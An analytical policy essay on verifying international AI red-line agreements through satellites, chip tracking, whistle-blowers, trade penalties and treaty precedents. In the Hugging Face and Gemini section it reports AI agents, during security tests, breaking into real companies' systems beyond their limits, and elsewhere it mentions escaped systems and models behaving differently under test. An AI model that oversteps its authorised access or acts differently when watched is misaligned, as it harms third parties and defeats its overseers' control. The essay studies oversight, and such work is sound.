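According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. Power consumption is another clue to a large site. If states had to declare only sites above 10 megawatts, a government could split a secret project between several 9-megawatt buildings and possibly avoid both the duty to declare and the satellites. Splitting the project would once have crippled it, but Scher and Thiergart (2024),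 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in training methods to let many data centres work as one. They consider tracking AI chips more promising than looking for hidden buildings.

Chips are easier to follow because so few companies make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the memory those chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

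Most of those owners are presumably harmless. But 2 per cent of the untraced chips would be 90,000, and if they were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they could train a model above the American states' reporting threshold in about a month. Sales records also favour the United States and its partners, which control most of the supply chain and can learn a good deal about Chinese purchases, while China cannot learn as much about American ones.

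All of this evidence concerns hardware, but few of the red lines do. A large undeclared site might be a sign of a secret attempt to build self-improving AI. Finding one would not help detect an escaped system, which can run on a few rented machines, or an army that uses a modest model to design weapons. Even at a known site, the same chips may run a chatbot for part of the day and military research for the rest.

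Outsiders usually need human sources to learn what a project is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, so the state would have to cooperate, and much of the technology does not exist yet. The other three are whistle-blower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Interviews also require the state to grant access, but insiders can contact a foreign government, and spies can operate, without the state's consent. Baker and colleagues regard whistle-blower programmes as relatively simple and nearly ready to use, but they are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

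If each of 50 people on a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is about 39 per cent, close to the 40 per cent in the illustration. With ten people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The Soviet record suggests that 1 per cent is far too high for a closely watched workforce, since tens of thousands of people worked on the programme for some fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. An AI project could also be much smaller.

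Governments can pass what they learn to an international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the IAEA benefited from satellite images and documents that states supplied about Iran. The draft also borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation. An agreement without inspectors could include the same promise, because it doesn't require states to let anyone onto their territory.

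However, better observation can discourage full reporting. Daley warns that analysis that detects a banned training run can also reveal how fast a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A government that fears this will put less in its reports, which leaves other governments more uncertain and more inclined to spy.

Released models are the easiest to check. Even when the weights are not public, a foreign laboratory can pay for access and test whether a model helps with weapons or poses as a human. Nobody outside a company can run these tests on a model the company uses only internally.

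| Source | Red lines it could help to expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Self-improvement, if it needs a large site | Small sites; no view of what the chips are doing |
| Chip sales | Self-improvement, if it needs many chips | Smuggled, older and rented chips |
| National intelligence | Weapons uplift for the state's own military; AI control of nuclear launches; self-improvement | Governments may keep it secret or get it wrong |
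| Insiders | Any, including those a government crosses itself | Small, loyal teams; false claims |
| Victims | Cyberattacks; replication onto other people's computers | May not notice, or may not know who attacked |
| Tests of released models | Weapons uplift for private groups; AI posing as a human | Internal models; systems that behave differently under test |

Reports from victims and tests of models cost little, but they mostly expose breaches by companies. When a government itself wants to break a ban, outsiders depend on spies and defectors to find out whether it has. Without inspection, these are the bans that states are least likely to keep and the hardest to check.

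Timing matters as much as coverage. As Daley puts it, a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Most of the sources in the table are slow.

### Hugging Face and Gemini

Two cases from 2026 show how well outside sources work when nobody appears to be lying. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. The company detected it and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It knew that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

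Hugging Face, the victim, went public five days before the developer did. If the United States had filed a report on 15 July that mentioned no breach by an American developer, the report would have been false even though the officials who signed it were honest. Hugging Face could have reported the attack, but its government could not have told anyone which developer to ask.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI took the affected software offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The managers responsible for incidents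 had not grasped how significant the agents' behaviour was. A duty to report what the company "knows" would have achieved little here, because the people who would have written the report did not have the facts.

The disclosure prompted another company, Anthropic, to review records of its own tests, and it found that its models had broken into three real companies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed until that week. Victims are evidently not a dependable source of reports, even when they are businesses with their own computer staff. But one public report can lead to others that nobody would otherwise have written, which is a good reason to circulate incident reports widely.

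Google took longer to go public. In May its Gemini model also broke into three companies' systems during a test. The test was run by Irregular, an outside firm that had been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. That was at least 110 days after they happened and about seven weeks after Google heard of them.

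Google told the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). But it saw no need to tell the public. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's reasons: the model stopped each time it identified a system as real, nobody suffered any harm, and the episode resembled a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

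Google may well be right about the harm, but the comparison with bug bounties is weak, because a company that offers one has invited people to test its systems and these three had not. Their experience was a near miss, and Google alone decided that it did not count. Under a duty to report every unauthorised intrusion, Google would not have had that choice.

The agreement could also require testing firms to report directly to the national authority. Irregular knew about incidents at several competing laboratories, and no single laboratory could have known about them all. Irregular was not neutral, since its own tests had given the models internet access by mistake, and a testing firm may hesitate to report the clients who pay it. A legal duty would make reporting easier, because a client could hardly blame the firm for obeying the law. With such a duty, an American regulator would have heard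 about Gemini in late July, without waiting for a newspaper to find out.

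## Attaching consequences and adding stronger checks later

Under the minimal model, a government that never requires testing firms to report, or never files a report itself, faces no penalty. Negotiators could change this without adding inspections by making trade or aid depend on whether a state has passed the laws and filed the reports. They could also accept a weak agreement now and include a way to add stronger checks later. Governments did both when regulating the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and few treaties have worked as well.

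### An audit of the rules

The IDAIS scientists who met in Beijing wanted access to world markets to depend on an audit of each country's AI rules. They did not specify who would do the auditing, or whether a country that failed would lose market access only for its AI products or more broadly.

Aviation already has safety audits with a commercial penalty for failing. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails may not open new routes to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing flights but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had amended its aviation law.

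Auditors of AI rules would read the statutes, count the testers and go through the regulator's files on a sample of models, all without entering a laboratory. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to bear the burden of proving, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. Auditors could therefore check in each file whether the regulator had demanded this evidence.

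This is much less intrusive than inspecting a laboratory, but it goes a step beyond the minimal model because outsiders would see a regulator's records. A less demanding audit could rely on published laws and the state's own reports, as the Resolution 1540 experts do, but a government could pass it with a law it never enforced.

The scientists expected their arrangement to prevent the development of systems that breach the red lines. That seems optimistic, because a regulator could pass every part of the audit while the country's defence ministry ran a project the regulator hadn't been told about.

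### Trade bans and aid in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 banned its members from importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting the chemicals to them starting in 1993. In 1993 members also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing the chemicals from non-members. They considered banning goods made using the chemicals, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided that this was impractical because customs officers would find no trace of the chemicals. AI software would pose the same problem, because officials can count chips in a shipment but cannot tell whether a forbidden system helped to write a program.

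A non-member could avoid the bans by supplying data showing that it met the treaty's limits. The trade measures therefore pressured states to comply and report as well as to sign.

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such bans change the arithmetic of joining. A country does better inside the treaty when

s × L > c

A country should join when sL is greater than c, where s is the share of its trade in the banned goods that it does with members, L is what it would lose if all that trade stopped, and c is what it would cost to comply. If L is 40 and c is 10, the country should join once members account for more than a quarter of the trade. Each new member raises s for every country still outside, so membership can grow quickly after a slow start. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so s was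 high from the first day.

The treaty also gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay those countries' additional costs. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every member of the UN had joined the treaty.

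It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans achieved. No large country stayed outside long enough to test them, and chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time, which lowered c. The threat probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992.

The protocol has no permanent team of inspectors, and members report their own production and consumption, but outsiders can detect banned chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. An AI agreement could copy the protocol's trade bans and fund, but air monitoring could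 not detect escaped models.

### What members could withhold or offer

| Lever | Who holds it | Force against a smaller state | Force against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Strong | Washington already uses it against China; the others depend on American protection |
| Rented computing power | Mostly American and Chinese cloud companies | Strong | Weak, because both have their own |
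| Access to consumers | The EU, India, Japan and other large markets | Moderate | Moderate, with a risk of retaliation |
| Government purchasing | Every government | Weak | Moderate if many governments act together |
| Technical help | States with good testing institutes | Strong where the state wants help | None |

Chips most resemble the ozone chemicals because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its commentary also suggests offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that wanted data centres but had no chip industry would have a strong reason to join.

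Suspending cloud access would be a better penalty for small failures than withholding chips. A supplier can suspend an account in minutes and restore it as quickly when the overdue report arrives, whereas nobody can recall chips that have already shipped. Suspension would also hurt innocent customers, so members might begin by blocking only new contracts.

For most states, technical help would probably do more than any penalty. A fund that paid for ten testers in each of 50 countries, at $100,000 per tester, would cost $50 million a year. That is close to what donors first pledged per year to the ozone fund, before adjusting for inflation. The fund could also pay for shared testing software and time on large computers. States would qualify by passing the laws and filing their first declaration, so the money would arrive when officials most needed it.

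A penalty changes a government's behaviour only if the government can end the penalty by complying. The United States limited chip sales to China to slow its military and technological progress, and would presumably keep the limits however well China observed the red lines. To turn the limits into an incentive, Washington would have to offer China more chips in return for better compliance, but it left chips out of its September proposal for an incident channel.

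### Penalties for the two largest powers

When governments negotiated the ozone treaty, the United States was a leading producer of ozone-depleting chemicals and wanted an agreement. It now has the most control over AI chips, but it opposes international regulation of AI. If it stayed out of an AI agreement, the members would have to find other ways to put pressure on it.

The EU has the best means of attaching consequences to a red-lines agreement. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the EU could in principle tie that power to the agreement. But European businesses depend on American models and would pay part of the cost. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The balance of losses that favoured the ozone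 treaty also works against the members here, because Washington fears losing a race to China and no plausible loss of European sales would outweigh that fear.

China and the United States can hurt each other. In October 2025 China tightened its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and cars need, and within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce in their trade war. Each is therefore the most credible enforcer against the other, but each would also expect retaliation if it imposed a penalty.

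Even some very strict proposals would let some countries block inspections of themselves. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an executive council could call a challenge inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China.

Companies are easier to penalise than their governments. The EU keeps a list of airlines that may not fly there, and it can add a single carrier without starting a trade dispute with the carrier's home country. Members could likewise refuse a particular AI model if its developer would not show that a competent authority had examined its test logs. The developer could meet this requirement by letting a European or Japanese authority examine the logs, even if its own government had not joined the agreement. This would protect foreign customers from careless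 companies, but it would not restrain an American or Chinese military project, because such a project has no foreign customers.

### Keeping reports candid

Penalties can also spoil the reports. Suppose a government has discovered a breach that nobody else knows about. If it counts only penalties, it will report the breach when

R < q × C

where R is the penalty for a breach it reports itself, C is the penalty for one it hides, and q is the chance that others find out. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a penalty of 50 for hiding a breach, the government will own up only if the penalty for doing so is below 5. Tougher penalties all round would not help. If both rise tenfold, admitting a breach still has to cost less than a tenth as much as hiding it.

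The United States has applied this principle to aviation since 1976. Pilots can confidentially report mistakes to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation authority normally waives the penalty. The scheme has collected well over a million reports.

The ozone treaty has a similar procedure for governments. A member that expects to miss a target despite honest efforts can report itself. Russia and several of its neighbours did so in 1995, when they could not meet the deadline for ending the use of the main chemicals. The other members asked for more data, made international aid depend on progress, and limited Russian exports despite Russia's objections. Russia closed its last factories for those chemicals at the end of 2000, with the help of foreign money. Combining pressure with help seems to have worked, though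 a government with a secret to protect would have had less reason to report itself.

An AI agreement should therefore attach its trade penalties to failures that are visible without a confession, such as a missing law, an overdue declaration, an unanswered question or a destroyed log. An incident report filed on time should bring no international penalty, even if a system crossed a red line. The company responsible could still face its own country's courts.

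This leaves a gap that no choice of penalties can close. A government that passes the laws, files its reports on time and hides a military project would keep its market access. Raising the penalty for a hidden breach helps in theory, because the incentive condition multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection. But other governments may not impose a very large penalty on doubtful evidence.

### When weak agreements grew stronger

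Some of these weaknesses might matter less if governments could correct them later. The ozone agreements are the usual example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 covered only research and data exchange, but its negotiators agreed to keep working on a protocol and hoped to adopt it by 1987. Two months after they finished the convention, British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on schedule in 1987.

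The protocol then made its limits fairly easy to strengthen. Panels of experts review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Members used this procedure in 1990 and 1992 to adopt the complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

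Nuclear safeguards also grew stronger. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but they concentrated on the material that Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in other buildings there and elsewhere. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections of undeclared places, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more and admit inspectors at short notice to look for undeclared material. About 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

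Even in the nuclear case, there were limits to adding stronger checks. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Neither case transfers easily to AI. The IAEA already had inspectors, a budget and a board that could decide by vote, so its history is evidence about expanding inspection rather than starting it. The ozone rules tightened while substitutes were making them cheaper to follow. Restraint in AI may get harder every year, because the systems governments would have to give up keep getting more useful.

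### Half a century without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the main evidence that a weak agreement can take the place of a strong one. Britain's original 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks with biological weapons, but under the final text, complaints go to the Security Council.

Governments returned to the subject in 1991. A group of government experts called VEREX identified 21 measures that might help, some carried out on site and some from a distance. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) quotes VEREX's September 1993 conclusion that some of these measures would strengthen the convention. The following year the parties set up another group to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2001 that group's chairman had a text of about 200 pages, which included compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and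 investigations of suspected breaches.

The United States rejected that text in July 2001, arguing that the measures would put its secrets at risk and would not catch a determined cheat. The second objection had some force, because biological material is harder to account for than nuclear material. An inspector can compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it, but living organisms multiply and die. AI models are even harder to account for, since anyone with access to the files can copy them exactly and leave the originals in place.

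The group worked by consensus, so one government's refusal ended the negotiations. Richard Guthrie writes in his CBW Events reports that several delegations had wanted to continue. He also notes that nobody has thoroughly examined the science of verifying the convention since VEREX finished its work.

The parties did not create a new working group with verification on its agenda until 2022. The group also had six other topics to cover, with 15 days of meetings a year, and the parties urged it to finish by the end of 2025. Its rules again required consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman circulated that October, proposed another working group to develop verification measures. This group would consider visits, compulsory declarations and investigations, and report to the review conference after next, probably in about 2032.

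Delegates at the August 2025 session had discussed that plan for only a couple of days. Officials put the cost of the new group at about $600,000 a year, nearly a third of the convention's budget. Most delegations liked the idea, but the session ended with only a procedural report.

In December the delegates went through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. By Tuesday evening they were on page 8, and when the session ended on Friday they had just reached page 21, with about half the text agreed. Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and Guthrie could not tell whether its delegates wanted a better text or were trying to use up the time. The chairman told the delegates, "Consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council." He tried to stop single delegations from holding up the work by ignoring amendments that no other delegation supported.

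The annual meeting of all the parties came next. It was scheduled for three days but ended on the first, because Russia objected for the third year running to the rules on observers. The chair suspended the session for 20 minutes to seek a compromise, but the talks lasted 90 minutes and failed. Delegates from 119 countries attended in Geneva. They agreed on neither rules of procedure nor a programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

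CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) describes how negotiators made some progress in August 2026 by working in small groups behind closed doors. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they left Geneva without an agreed text and that officials circulated a seventh revision of the draft six days later. The group's last scheduled session was set for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if negotiators agreed on a text there, a review conference would still have to approve it and could reopen it. Guthrie estimated in 2025 that a new organisation for the convention was at least a decade away.

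### What Washington and Beijing want for biology

China supports a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, and repeated this in a November 2025 policy paper that CBW Events quotes. This is a stronger commitment to outside checks than China has made on AI. It has required little of China so far, because other governments have blocked the talks.

The American position is less settled. Three months after President Trump promised an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, his administration held an event about the system alongside the December 2025 meeting. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, attended, but many details remained unresolved.

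An AI system could help by reading all the declarations, which hardly any official does, and comparing them with scientific papers and equipment sales. Guthrie warned that if governments trained a shared system on classified intelligence, the intelligence might leak, and that an accused state would have little reason to accept conclusions nobody could explain. Without visits, the system would also have to rely on whatever states chose to declare and outsiders happened to know.

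### Stepping stone or substitute

The record of the Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence against treaties without inspection than it looks. In 1971 the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspectors, so the alternative to a weak convention may have been no convention at all. The convention also included a promise to seek "early agreement" on chemical weapons, and that promise led to the Chemical Weapons Convention 21 years later.

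Many members have repeatedly asked for inspection, and most have not treated the convention as a reason to do without it. These requests failed because any government could block agreement. The United States did so in 2001, and Russia and Iran have done so more recently.

| Agreement | Checks at the start | Who can tighten the rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Research and data only | Two thirds of members, for chemicals already covered | Binding cuts after two years |
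| Nuclear safeguards | Inspection of declared material | The agency's board, but each state chooses whether to accept the Additional Protocol | Wider inspection six years after the discoveries in Iraq |
| Biological weapons | Complaints to the Security Council | All parties together | No inspectors after 54 years |

The voting rule is only part of the explanation. A majority vote would not have made the United States accept visits in 2001, and a protocol without the United States would have left out the largest biotechnology industry. Still, the other members could have built the organisation, trained its inspectors and waited for a more sympathetic US administration. A weak agreement on AI seems likely to become stronger only if most of its members can change it over the objections of a few. If every change needs unanimity, governments should assume that the first version will stay as it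 is for a long time.

### Disclosure before inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketches how a weak arrangement could develop into a strict one. MIRI presents this sequence as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
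|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; track chips and declare limited data; start research on verification |
| 2 | Open secure channels; exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems; announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | Negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify how chips are used |
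| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force, with inspectors and other countries |
| 5 | Use the time gained to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | Build it safely |

The minimal model would fit at about the second stage, although MIRI's version has no national bans at that point. The yearly reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and size of the data centres, but would leave out weights and algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily make similar disclosures using the same forms.

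The fourth stage, the full agreement, goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' reporting threshold. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips. The scenario sets no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so two governments comfortable with the second stage could stay there indefinitely, as the parties to the biological convention have with their declarations.

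MIRI's reasoning suggests that relying for long on a weak agreement without inspection would be dangerous, because delay gives chips time to spread and more companies time to learn to make them, which would make monitoring harder. But if verifying the use of data centres takes the five years that Harack and colleagues estimate, a government that insisted on reliable inspection from the start would have no agreement in the meantime. The sensible course is to sign the weak agreement and start work on verification the same day.

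Some parts of MIRI's full agreement need no inspectors and could go into the first version. A state asked about a possible breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. Members would offer asylum to whistle-blowers and their families, and would treat retaliation against them as a violation.

### Clauses for growth

Review dates are the simplest provision. MIRI's draft requires a conference every three years, though according to its commentary the interval may need to be shorter. Two years would be better for AI. A date alone achieves little: the Biological Weapons Convention has had nine review conferences and still has no verification system.

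The default outcome when a conference fails to agree matters more. Normally nothing changes, which rewards delay. An agreement could instead require audits of national regulators to begin in the third year unless two thirds of members vote to postpone them for a year. MIRI's draft takes a milder approach, letting a technical body change definitions and methods unless the executive council vetoes the change.

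The United States and China might refuse to sign an agreement that a majority could tighten without their consent. Negotiators could let a state opt out of a new check by giving public notice, but a state that did so would not get the certificate its companies need to sell freely in other members' markets. An agreement that expired unless members strengthened it would put more pressure on everyone, but a government that disliked the red lines could end them by doing nothing.

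Automatic triggers would allow action under the agreement without waiting for the next conference. Each trigger should depend on a fact that the body receiving the reports can establish without the cooperation of the state concerned.

| Event | How the body would know | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| No law on a red line two years after joining | Published statutes | Loss of the market certificate |
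| Two declarations missed, or experts' questions unanswered for 60 days | Its own files | An audit of that state's regulator |
| Two governments give conflicting accounts of an incident | Their reports | An audit of both regulators |
| An AI system causes serious harm in another country | The victims | Audits in every state with a large developer |
| A verification tool passes a joint trial | Published results | A vote within six months on using it |

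The fourth trigger applies to every state with a large developer so that it does not single out a government for reporting harm candidly. If the developer's country faced an audit and its rivals did not, its officials would have a reason to play down the harm.

The last trigger depends on members building the tools together. The draft on biological weapons encourages states to hold practice inspections with industry and share the findings. AI companies would worry about theft, but a trial could use a model whose weights are already public, so a failed trial would lose only the money spent on it. American and Chinese engineers could load such a model into a data centre in a third country. One team would run a mixture of permitted and forbidden training, and the other would try to tell them apart with a monitoring device that both had examined.

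Rival governments have worked on how to verify a treaty before agreeing to it. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientists from both sides of the Cold War to work out how to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. The group ran worldwide tests of seismic stations in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When negotiators finished the comprehensive test ban in 1996, much of the design for its monitoring network was ready. The treaty has still not entered into force, but the network operates and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.
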